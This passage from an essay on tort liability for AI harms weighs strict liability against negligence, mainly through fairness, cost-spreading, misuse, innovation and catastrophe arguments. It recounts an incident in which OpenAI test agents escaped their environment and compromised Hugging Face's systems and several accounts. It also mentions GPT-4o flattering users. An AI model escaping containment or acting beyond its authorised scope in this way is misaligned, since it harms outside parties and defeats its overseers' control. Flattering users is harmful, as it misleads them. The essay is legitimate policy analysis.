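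How much the proof problem adds to the case for strict liability therefore depends on how often hidden carelessness causes AI accidents. If it causes nearly all of them, Ramakrishnan's rule solves most of the problem without strict liability. If many accidents happen despite good care, there is no carelessness to prove in those cases, and strict liability for them needs some other justification.

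### Profit and one-sided risks

Fairness may be one reason to hold AI developers in particular strictly liable. Gregory Keating, an American tort scholar, argues that those who profit from a risk should bear the cost of the accidents that come with it. He defends enterprise liability, the idea that a business should pay for the injuries its operations predictably produce, just as it pays for wages and electricity. A careful developer can't say in advance which clinic its agents will hurt, but it knows that if it sells enough agents, they will hurt somebody. Keating's argument is close to the fairness argument that Coleman finds in Calabresi.

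Keating also gives cost-spreading a more defensible role. A business can divide the cost of an accident among the people who benefit from the risk, so strict liability burdens each of them far less than a negligence rule burdens the victim. Spreading matters here because it lightens the burden, not because the best spreader should always pay. Coca-Cola gained nothing from the agent, so it owes nothing. This answers much of the corrective-justice objection, since it bases the developer's duty to pay on its relation to the accident. But it doesn't distinguish AI from other industries. Enterprise liability began with workers' compensation, and its reasoning covers trucking companies and supermarkets as well as AI developers.

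Fletcher's principle is more selective. He argues that victims have a right to compensation when a defendant exposes them to a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose on the defendant. A plane endangers the people whose houses it flies over, and they don't endanger the plane, so the owner should pay for ground damage without proof of fault. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who causes a collision should pay only if negligent. The same reasoning distinguishes wild animals from pet dogs. Most people have pets, children or friends who create small risks for the neighbors, and these roughly cancel out, but few people keep a wild animal such as a tiger, so those who do impose a risk that their neighbors don't impose on them.

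Fletcher can therefore explain why the law might treat AI agents more strictly than cars. Most adults drive and put one another at risk, but the clinic did nothing that put the developer, the deployer or the marketing agency at comparable risk. Search engines are harder to classify, but they pose so little physical danger to strangers that it probably counts as an ordinary risk of living near other people.

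If most businesses ran agents that occasionally damaged other people's systems, the risk between those businesses would become reciprocal, as it is between drivers. Fletcher says that when risks are reciprocal, strict liability only exchanges the risk of being hurt for the risk of having to pay. He allows one exception, for someone who wants to shift the losses of the unlucky to the rest of the community, which is the cost-spreading argument. But even if all the users endangered one another, they wouldn't endanger the developer. Whether the developer's liability should remain strict depends on whether it counts as creating the risk together with its users or only as supplying the tool, as a carmaker does.

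The other complication is that Fletcher would excuse defendants who couldn't have known of the risk, which makes his rule more lenient than full strict liability. This excuse might have helped the developer of the first AI agents, but it is weak now that agents' unwanted behavior is in the news.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, makes a fairness argument about automation itself. It starts from the idea that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines can't give. Someone who gives a machine a task that calls for such attention is knowingly choosing not to provide it, and should pay for the resulting harm even if using the machine was reasonable. The article's examples are driverless cars, robot journalists and facial recognition. The argument fits a chatbot that replaces a counselor fairly well, but an agent clearing disk space less well. It also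 applies mainly to whoever chose to use the machine, who is often not the developer. And it implies that a driverless car's owner owes compensation on grounds that don't apply to a human driver, even if the car is much safer, which many people will find hard to accept.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), OpenAI hadn't released the model and had turned off its safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that the model was its own.

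Nobody has published a full account of the losses. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. Its chief executive decided not to sue, and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and a complete record of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The $100 million is not an estimate of damage. There were other victims. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent compromised accounts on four services.

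Cost-spreading is a weak reason to make OpenAI pay Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so it couldn't spread the cost over sales of it, and a single bill for past harm falls mainly on shareholders anyway. Hugging Face has investors too, so compensation would mostly move the loss from one group of investors to another and add legal fees. The argument would be stronger for a small business or an individual that lost something important through one of the other compromised accounts.

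The deterrence argument applies more directly. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and OpenAI decided how many such tests to run, how capable a model to use and how securely to contain it. Under negligence, OpenAI could run as many as it liked without paying for escapes, as long as its precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, each escape would cost it money. This would work even if customers never saw a higher price, because OpenAI itself chooses how much to test. But developers also learn what their models can do through testing, and they might do less of it if it were more expensive. OpenAI may also have reacted without a court judgment against it, since Cross reports that the company has slowed its research.

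For five days Hugging Face couldn't have named a defendant, and OpenAI had the fullest records of the test. Under strict liability, Hugging Face wouldn't have had to prove carelessness, but it would still have had to find out whose agents were involved. Strict liability might even have made that harder. Ramakrishnan warns that developers who must pay for any harm traced to them have more reason to avoid creating evidence of the link. OpenAI came forward, but a rule that made doing so more expensive might discourage the next company.

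Hugging Face might not need strict liability, because it might be able to prove fault. Breaking into another company's computers would be a crime if a person did it, so the agent's behavior is a malfunction under Ramakrishnan's first definition, and a jury could infer carelessness. This holds even if Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey is right to deny that the agent ran amok. He says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026): "It was asked to do something, and it did it." There may also be direct evidence of carelessness. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident in September. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

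The suit relies on a California computer-crime statute that covers people who act "knowingly and without permission," as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The plaintiffs also cite a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously but doesn't make them strictly liable.

The kind of loss could be a bigger obstacle than fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging anything, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigation and security. He thinks tort law currently offers no remedy, and proposes that courts create one by borrowing from computer-crime law. Hugging Face has a better claim if its systems were damaged, but the cost of checking undamaged ones might be purely economic loss. Product liability would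 be a poor fit because it generally doesn't cover a model that escapes from a company's internal tests before any sale.

The fairness case against OpenAI is strong. OpenAI stood to profit from the model, and Hugging Face gained nothing from the risk, which is enough for Keating. The risk was also nonreciprocal, since nothing suggests that Hugging Face exposed OpenAI to a similar one. Under Fletcher's principle, the only remaining question is whether OpenAI could have known. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented," which might support an excuse. But Cross reports that the agents' activity against Hugging Face began in May, and if OpenAI could have noticed it then, it has no excuse for what happened in July.

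### Which reasons are specific to AI

Two of these reasons apply especially to AI without relying on catastrophe. One is Fletcher's, which applies because AI agents currently expose many people to risks that those people don't impose on anyone else. This distinguishes agents from cars and most other everyday products. Fletcher's reason supports strict liability much better for harm to strangers, like the clinic and Hugging Face, than for harm to people who chose to use a chatbot. It will also become less convincing for harm between businesses as more of them run agents.

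The other reason is Weil's point about undiscovered precautions. Every industry has some accidents that reasonable care doesn't prevent, but AI developers can follow the best current practice and still not know what their models will do. Having to pay for the remaining accidents gives them an incentive to find out, and they are the people best able to do so. This reason should last longer than Fletcher's, because it depends on how poorly developers understand their models rather than on how few people use them. It would be much weaker if safety testing became as reliable for AI agents as it is for brakes.

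## Benefits to outsiders, misuse and the effect on innovation

Premise 5 of the cost-spreading argument is that spreading losses is worth more than the liability system costs. Besides legal overhead, those costs include the benefits lost if liability makes a developer withhold a useful product. Nobody compensates the people who would have used it or benefited indirectly, because the law doesn't treat going without a product as an injury.

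### Paying for all the harm without collecting all the benefit

This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. A developer would have to pay for all the harm its model causes, but it collects only part of the benefit, so it may withhold functions that do more good than harm. His examples include models that work much as they should:

- A coding tutor teaches a beginner so well that he can break into a crypto wallet and steal what is in it.
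- A medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies.
- A chatbot answers a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, and the user takes an overdose.

Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe damages in all three cases. The easiest way to avoid paying them would be to make its AI teach less, diagnose less and refuse more questions.

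Suppose people ask a chatbot a million dosage questions a year. The answers are worth $2 million to them and lead to $500,000 of harm. Answering brings the developer an extra $100,000 in subscriptions. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefits against the harm would find it reasonable to answer, so the developer would keep answering. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $400,000 a year by answering, so it would refuse, and the public would be $1.5 million a year worse off.

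The flat subscription fee causes much of this problem. If the developer could charge an extra 50 cents per question, people who valued an answer at $2 would pay, and the developer would keep the function. The objection is therefore strongest for flat subscriptions and free services, and weaker for businesses that pay by use. But no pricing scheme lets the developer charge for every benefit. The tutor's other pupils may write software that they give away, and a correct diagnosis may stop an infection from spreading.

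The medical case is more complicated because doctors also make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms instead of seeing a doctor. Doctors would have missed 15 serious illnesses among them. The chatbot misses 10, including six that doctors would also have missed, so it causes four missed diagnoses and prevents nine. At $200,000 each, a strictly liable developer owes $800,000, or $80 per user, and gets no credit for the $1.8 million of harm it prevented. Doctors pay only for negligence, so the law would favor the less accurate option.

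Users who understood these figures should still want the chatbot. Five fewer missed diagnoses are worth $1 million, or $100 per user, and the right to compensation is worth another $80. Even if every dollar of compensation required a dollar of overhead, each user would pay $160 for $180 of value. But the developer of a free chatbot can't collect the $160, and few users would know the figures.

None of this helps a developer whose model plainly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability limited to clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, although he would rather handle them through negligence law. Hardly anyone benefits when an agent breaks into a neighboring account and deletes files there. Making the developer pay the clinic might still lead it to build agents that keep stopping to ask permission, but that is a much smaller loss than having no medical chatbot.

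### Should an activity stop if it can't pay for its damage?

In *Powell v. Fall*, sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a farmer's haystack. The court made the engine's owner pay. The judge reasoned that a machine whose profits wouldn't cover the damage it caused was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." An advocate of strict liability can say the same about a chatbot whose revenue doesn't cover the harm it does.

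Ramakrishnan replies that developers choose whom to sell to and what the model will do, as well as whether to release it or close down. Some users of consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a developer facing strict liability might prefer business customers even if the two markets would otherwise be equally profitable. Within each market, it also makes many smaller decisions, such as how freely the model discusses medicines. He also thinks the judge's reasoning relies on an idealized market, since liability has probably driven valuable products such as vaccines off the market.

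He is right that revenue can be a poor measure of value. The traction engine's owner could charge farmers and hauliers for most of what the engine did for them, so a loss would have been good evidence that it wasn't worth running. A chatbot's losses are much weaker evidence when its users pay nothing for it.

But the judge also reasoned that neither the community nor the injured person should bear the loss. Large benefits to other people don't refute this. If a million people gain from AI agents, society has a reason to allow the agents, but not to make one clinic pay for the damage. It would be fairer for everyone who benefits to contribute, and a subsidy is one way to arrange that.

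### Subsidies

In his 2018 article on uncommon activities, Shavell gives the example of a blasting job that does $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits that the firm can't charge for. Ideally the price would rise by $4,000, the net harm to outsiders. Under strict liability it rises by $5,000, and under negligence it doesn't rise at all. Shavell concedes that neither rule alone gives the right amount of blasting, but the price would be right if the government also paid the strictly liable firm $1,000 per job.

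Even without the subsidy, strict liability comes closer in this example. Its price is $1,000 too high, while the negligence price is $4,000 too low. If demand is a straight line and every job costs the same, the loss to society grows with the square of the error, so negligence does 16 times as much damage. More generally, let *h* be the harm to outsiders and *b* the benefit to them. The price errors are *b* under strict liability and *h* − *b* under negligence, so strict liability does better when

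*b* < *h*/2.

Legal costs make strict liability less attractive than this. But under the formula, an outside benefit justifies a negligence rule only if it is more than half as large as the harm. That threshold is a good deal lower if lawsuits are expensive. Ramakrishnan argues that a technology as general as AI is especially likely to benefit outsiders. This is plausible, but the size of the benefit relative to the harm will vary by function. Answering medical questions probably meets the threshold, while letting agents clear disk space unsupervised may not.

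Weil also prefers subsidies. He argues that exempting developers from liability for some of the harm they cause is a subsidy, and a badly targeted one. This is a good point, because the developers who gain most from the exemption are those who do the most uncompensated harm, whether or not they do any good. He adds that Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants and other support for AI. He would accept the exemption only if liability reduced the benefits of AI by more than it reduced the risks, and only if the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits.

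Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't affect which useful things a developer lets its model do. If the government gives the dosage chatbot's developer $10 million, the developer still loses $400,000 by answering dosage questions, so it will take the money and refuse to answer them. Only a payment of at least 40 cents per answer would change that decision. Officials would need great expertise to set such payments for every useful thing a model can do. He doesn't expect any legislature to attempt this soon, and he thinks a court choosing a liability rule shouldn't assume that one will.

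He is right about general subsidies, which make it more profitable to be an AI developer without making it more profitable to answer any particular question. In some fields, targeted subsidies are more practical than he allows. Governments already pay doctors per visit, and they could pay the developer of an approved medical chatbot per consultation. It is much harder to imagine an official price for each piece of code that a criminal might misuse.

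Negligence law also requires someone to judge whether a function does more good than harm. That is easier than putting a dollar value on the good, but juries make mistakes and defending a lawsuit is expensive, so a developer may refuse useful requests under negligence too. Ramakrishnan admits this and proposes that judges dismiss more of these cases early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. Judges have less room to consider benefits under the Restatement (Third)'s test for abnormally dangerous activities, which explicitly excludes them as a factor (Simmons 2009).

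Premise 5 therefore withstands this objection fairly well for harm like the clinic's, but probably not for a free service that gives reasonable answers to difficult questions, unless the government pays for part of the service.

### Deliberate misuse and the Boeing dispute

The coding tutor example also raises the problem of deliberate misuse, because the pupil chose to steal. Many readers of Wentworth's post objected to his principle that manufacturers should generally pay even when someone misuses their product. One pointed out that a manufacturer can fix a confusing lever once and protect every careless user, but someone who wants to do harm will look for a way around the fix. Others compared AI to chainsaws and steel, whose makers don't pay when someone uses their products to commit murder.

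A reader also asked whether Boeing should have gone bankrupt after the September 11 attacks, since the hijackers used its planes. The argument that followed was mostly about numbers. The table shows how much the result depends on the value placed on each of the roughly 3,000 deaths.

| Damages per death | Total for 3,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| $150,000, one reader's figure for a typical life insurance payout | $450 million |
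| $3 million, near the top of a range for ordinary wrongful-death suits | $9 billion |
| $12.5 million, suggested by a reader who cited much larger awards | $37.5 billion |

These totals leave out about 6,000 injuries and an estimated $16 billion of property damage to businesses. Another reader cited an estimate of $35 billion for losses in New York City alone. Boeing was worth about $150 billion at the time of this discussion, but in 2001 its value was closer to the highest total in the table. Including the fall in the stock market would have raised the total above what Boeing could pay, though one reader thought it strange to charge Boeing for other people's reactions.

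Wentworth replied that planes benefit the world far more than the attacks harmed it. Under his rule, plane makers would have carried insurance and charged higher prices for years before the attacks. This would have worked only if somebody had estimated the risk by then. If nobody had, Boeing would have faced an enormous bill for past harm that it couldn't have recovered through later ticket prices.

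The numbers also don't show whether Boeing should have paid. After the attacks, US regulators required stronger cockpit doors, so a design change could apparently help stop hijackers. A rule that never held manufacturers liable for harm others cause deliberately would have given Boeing no reason to consider such a change before regulators required it. But airlines and airport security could also have stopped the hijackers, and Wentworth's own principle puts liability on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost.

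### Making the developer pay what the wrongdoer can't

In the discussion, Wentworth suggested a compromise. The manufacturer would compensate the victims and then sue the wrongdoer, so it would end up paying only what the wrongdoer couldn't pay. His main example was gun sellers, who would have to know their customers and insure everyone else against harm those customers cause.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analyze this rule, which they call residual-manufacturer liability. If a user does $300,000 of harm but has only $10,000, the user pays the $10,000 and the manufacturer pays the other $290,000. If users could always pay in full, Hay and Spier would hold only users liable, because users would be careful and demand safe products. When users can't pay in full, residual liability gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the design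 and raises the price to cover the harm. Such a user still takes too little care, with only $10,000 to lose.

The rule can backfire when users differ. Suppose an AI tool has 90 honest users, who would each pay $15 a year more than its current price, and ten penniless fraudsters, who each do $200 of harm a year and make far more than that from fraud. The developer owes $2,000 a year and adds $20 to everyone's fee. The honest users cancel. The developer then has to charge the fraudsters $200 each, which they pay. The rule has prevented no fraud, and the honest users have lost benefits worth $1,350 a year. Hay and Spier find that in cases like this it may be better not to hold the manufacturer liable at all.

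They assume that the manufacturer can't tell the two groups apart or control the product after selling it. That is true of most guns, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for fraud, close accounts and repair weaknesses as people find them. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI offers trusted access for risky cybersecurity work to users who verify their identity. Residual liability therefore suits hosted AI better than guns, though the monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat.

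Residual liability still doesn't deal well with the coding tutor. If the thief has spent the money, the developer must compensate the victim because its tutor taught the thief to program. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result, and even negligence law protects sellers from similar claims. For example, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a valid driver's license. Residual liability would be easier to defend if it covered only misuse that the developer could have detected or blocked, but courts would then be deciding something close to negligence.

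Deliberate harm is also harder to insure against. Insurers generally won't cover damage that their own customer causes on purpose, because the customer decides whether the loss happens, but they can cover a developer whose model helps a stranger commit fraud, just as they can cover a shop against burglary. The premium is hard to set because criminals change their methods once a developer blocks them, whereas careless users tend to make the same mistakes every year. Losses are also correlated, because if one criminal publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of others can use it the same day. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has far more possible misuses than a narrow one, and nobody can list them all in advance.

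### Models that anyone can download and change

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't close a fraudster's account or fix the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone can also retrain the model, sometimes to remove its safeguards.

In a milder example from Ramakrishnan, a developer supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may well be liable, but that no court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Courts have been similarly reluctant to hold makers of sound components liable when another company builds them into a defective product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that component makers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every such product.

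Weil takes a stricter view of downloadable models. He thinks Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models, could plausibly be liable if criminals did serious physical harm with a modified version. But he accepts that liability can't cover every consequence. For example, Meta wouldn't owe anything to people harmed by unsafe products that rival companies rushed out after learning from a published model. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of downloadable models may be necessary.

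The objection about outside benefits is most serious when developers publish their models' weights. Ramakrishnan mentions that published weights may allow independent safety research, protect users' privacy and weaken the market power of the largest companies. Since the copies bring in no revenue, the developer's easiest way to avoid damages is not to publish, and then everyone loses these benefits.

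Cost-spreading is a better reason to impose liability on a company that builds the model into a paid service than on the developer. But holding such companies liable wouldn't compensate victims of people who download a model and use it privately for crime. Wentworth suggested that open-source projects could protect themselves by operating through limited liability companies. That would protect the volunteers from financial ruin, but a company with no assets can't compensate anyone. A public fund could compensate victims if the government were willing to pay for harm done with models that generate no revenue to tax.

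### Contracts in place of tort law

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would let the parties to a sale divide most of the risk. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover and offer a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and private bodies could settle disputes quickly. Developers would have to publish basic information about their models' reliability and safety, and in return the law would shield them from tort claims. Ball doesn't mean these contracts to cover catastrophes.

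Such contracts would fix some of the faults of spreading liability costs through prices. If a developer charged more for riskier uses, customers who use its model for translation wouldn't subsidize those who use it to run agents. Customers would also know in advance what compensation they would get if something went wrong. Well-informed business customers might do better under these contracts than in court.

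Ordinary users might not be able to protect themselves by contract. Amir and colleagues found that companies selling AI legal advice often disclaim liability in their terms of service and describe the product as "legal information" or "self-help." A person who can't afford a lawyer is in no position to negotiate better terms. Ball's minimum terms could prevent this, but then the legislature would decide who bears the risk and leave only the details to the parties.

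A more basic problem is that the clinic never signed a contract. A reader of Ball's essay raised this objection and added that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what it could win in court without a contract. If the law shields the developer from tort claims, the clinic has nothing to bargain with, even if the developer could have found it beforehand.

Ball's proposal does say that contracts could include compensation for third parties, and he replied that contracts have long helped with some harms of this kind. The agency and the developer could agree that the developer will pay anyone the agent hurts, but they have little reason to do so unless a court would otherwise hold one of them liable. If a legislature required this promise in every contract, and required payment without proof of carelessness, the clinic would have the same protection as under strict liability. Contracts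 are therefore a good way for the developer, deployer and user to divide the cost, but courts or legislatures still have to decide whether they owe the clinic anything.

### Does liability reduce innovation?

Liability can discourage companies from developing products, but can also encourage them to develop safer ones. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low to moderate levels of expected liability, companies with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products, but at very high levels the effect was negative. At the sample average, liability raised R&D intensity, a measure of research effort relative to a company's size, by 15 percent.

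The study compares different companies at about the same time, so some of the link may arise because inventive companies attract more lawsuits. It is still evidence that more liability doesn't always reduce innovation. An AI developer that had to pay for deleted files might spend more on preventing deletions. But the study doesn't show where AI companies fall on the curve relating liability costs to innovation, and a few large verdicts could push those costs far above today's most cautious estimate.

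The best evidence of a harmful effect on innovation comes from medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied what happened when implant makers' suppliers became afraid of lawsuits. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened suppliers further, and many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

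Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to separate the effect on supplies from the effect of those products' failure. Their 2019 draft reports that the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but that implant patenting then fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The draft puts the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer dangerous implants.

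An AI developer that supplies a model to thousands of small companies is in some ways like DuPont. If medical applications brought in 2 percent of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it might ban them, and the companies that made them would have to find another supplier. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are start-ups that might go bankrupt when sued. The comparison is weaker where the developer controls the cause of the harm. DuPont sold a raw material and left device makers to judge whether it was suitable for implants, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model that gives bad advice. The study also measures the effect of a sudden fear of lawsuits, not the effect of replacing negligence with strict liability. Any clear rule about when suppliers must pay might have prevented much of the damage.

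Other studies by the same economists had mixed results. In an earlier one, they found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that after a lawsuit against a leading device company, both the company and its competitors became less likely to introduce new products of the same type. They found no such decline in other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. If AI followed this pattern, the chatbot suits might delay new companion chatbots without much effect on coding tools or basic research.

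Vaccines show how liability can threaten a product that benefits outsiders. In 1984, during a wave of lawsuits over the DTP vaccine, which also drove up its price, two of the three main US suppliers stopped selling it. Federal health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits the later federal compensation program with reviving vaccine research and bringing several new vaccines to market. Vaccines are an unusually favorable case for his objection, since each vaccinated child also protects others from infection, and most AI products don't benefit outsiders so directly. When Congress shielded the manufacturers, it also provided compensation for injured children, so the episode supports replacing liability with a fund more than leaving victims with nothing.

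The case of small aircraft is harder to interpret. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* lists private planes among the products best known for liability claims. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 private and business planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most suits over small planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and by 2000 the industry was delivering about 2,800 planes a year.

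That is a large recovery, but the economy was also booming in the late 1990s, and deliveries never came close to their earlier peak. Fuel prices, tax changes and a large supply of used planes had probably contributed to the decline as well. Unlike the implant study, these figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the decline or the recovery was due to liability.

The 1994 law dealt with a problem that some AI developers could also have. Planes stay in use for decades, so a manufacturer selling a few hundred new ones could face claims over many thousands of old ones. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts when the model becomes too risky to keep running, but it can't withdraw published weights, which people may still be using long after the developer has stopped making money from AI.

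## Catastrophic losses: what cannot be spread, and what the catastrophic-risk rationale adds

A developer can spread the clinic's $300,000 loss among its subscribers because few of them lose files at the same time. Spreading gets harder when many people have losses at once, and it fails when the total exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay. The catastrophic-risk rationale for strict liability starts with these unpayable losses, because a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

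### When losses arrive together

Suppose each subscriber to an AI service has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $10 per subscriber, and the standard deviation of one subscriber's loss, σ, is about $1,000. If the developer adds $10 to everyone's annual fee, it needs to know how much the average loss might differ from $10.

Let *n* be the number of subscribers and *r* the correlation between any two subscribers' losses. The variance of the total loss is the sum of *n* variances, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

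σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*].

With a million subscribers and *r* = 0, the standard deviation of the average is $1. With *r* = 0.01 it is about $100, ten times the surcharge. Adding subscribers barely reduces this, because only the 1/*n* terms shrink. With a billion subscribers, it would still be about $100.

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a single hidden flaw could produce, can concentrate losses in one year. Suppose the flaw has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any year and hits 1 percent of subscribers when it does. Each subscriber still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year 10,000 subscribers lose $100,000 each. Those losses total $1 billion, and the surcharge brings in $10 million a year, so the developer would need a century of surcharges to cover them. A company with $68 billion in annual revenue could pay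 this, but a start-up couldn't. If the flaw hit every subscriber, the losses would total $100 billion.

AI losses are likely to be correlated because so many products depend on so few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and the model began to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Every user of the updated model faced the same fault until OpenAI reversed the change a week later. A court ruling that expanded liability could also raise the cost of thousands of otherwise unrelated claims.

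Trout and colleagues point out two things that reduce the correlation. Most companies building on these models keep a backup from another supplier, and developers replace their software so quickly that hidden flaws have less time to accumulate. Researchers have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another, but no such attack had caused a major loss when the report appeared in July 2026.

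Losses can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the model. When the stock market falls, all the clients of an AI financial adviser lose money together. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues against enterprise liability in this case because it would make AI advisers insure outcomes they can't control.

### What insurers and governments can pay

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces the standard criteria for an insurable risk to six, including random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium that both sides can accept. Losses from an AI catastrophe have no obvious upper limit short of everyone's death. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says the largest insurance policies available today are around $10 billion. His interviewer notes that US regulators value a life at about $10 million,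 so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

The table compares that limit with larger sums. The figures for September 11 and COVID-19 come from Trout and colleagues and are in 2026 dollars.

| Loss or source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest insurance policies, in Weil's estimate | about $10 billion |
| September 11 attacks, deaths and property | $56 billion |
| September 11 attacks, including lost economic output | about $150 billion |
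| COVID-19, direct health-related losses in the United States | over $10 trillion |
| A million deaths at $10 million each | $10 trillion |
| Eight billion deaths at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion |

Insurers can get some extra cover from capital markets by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This cover is expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Trout and colleagues estimate that it makes up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.

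A disaster can also make insurance unavailable for smaller losses. After September 11, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer get the insurance their loans required, so planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped until the federal government stepped in. If insurers reacted similarly to an AI disaster, the software firm that sold the clinic's agent might be unable to buy cover even for a $300,000 claim.

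A government can spread a loss much further than a developer can. A $1 trillion loss comes to about $3,000 per American, and the government can borrow the money and repay it over decades. For losses of that size, the cost-spreading argument favors public compensation over developer liability. But even a government cannot spread every loss, because spreading moves losses from people who are badly hurt to people who are not. If a disaster cost everyone a fifth of their wealth, sharing the loss would achieve nothing, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

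### Why a company that can go bankrupt takes too little care

Suppose a developer has $50 billion to lose, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society but only $25 million to the developer, so if the precaution costs $100 million, the developer will skip it.

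Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, and in some cases it does worse than negligence. Suppose the precaution costs only $40 million, so a court would certainly consider a developer careless for skipping it.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost with the precaution | Developer's expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $40 million + $25 million = $65 million | $50 million |
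| Negligence | $40 million | $50 million |

Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution because doing so frees it from liability. Under strict liability, the precaution isn't worth its cost to the developer, which would still have to pay if the disaster happened. This advantage of negligence disappears if nobody knows which precautions would work, or if victims can't prove that the developer skipped one. Weil distrusts negligence for these two reasons. But the size of a catastrophe doesn't by itself favor strict liability.

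Developers would suffer in a global catastrophe too, which gives them some reason for caution, but Weil thinks that reason is far too weak. He imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, while the expected loss of life, at $10 million per life, is $80 billion. The bet is therefore bad for the world even though it looks excellent to the company.

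### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by adding AI development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that they should do so for some uses of AI. Developers admit they don't fully know what their technology can do, so a victim would struggle to show what harm a careful developer should have foreseen. Henson compares AI with nuclear power, whose pioneers also recognized that it could do enormous harm they didn't fully understand.

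Her worked example is much less dramatic: a widely used health-care tool that selects patients for extra care and prefers White patients to Black ones. She applies the six factors of § 520 and concludes that the tool arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. The example is difficult for her argument because a careful company can probably reduce a bias that can be measured. She would also drop the common-usage and location factors for AI. Shavell likewise wants to abolish the common-usage limit, but without it, it is hard to explain why blasting should face strict liability and driving should not.

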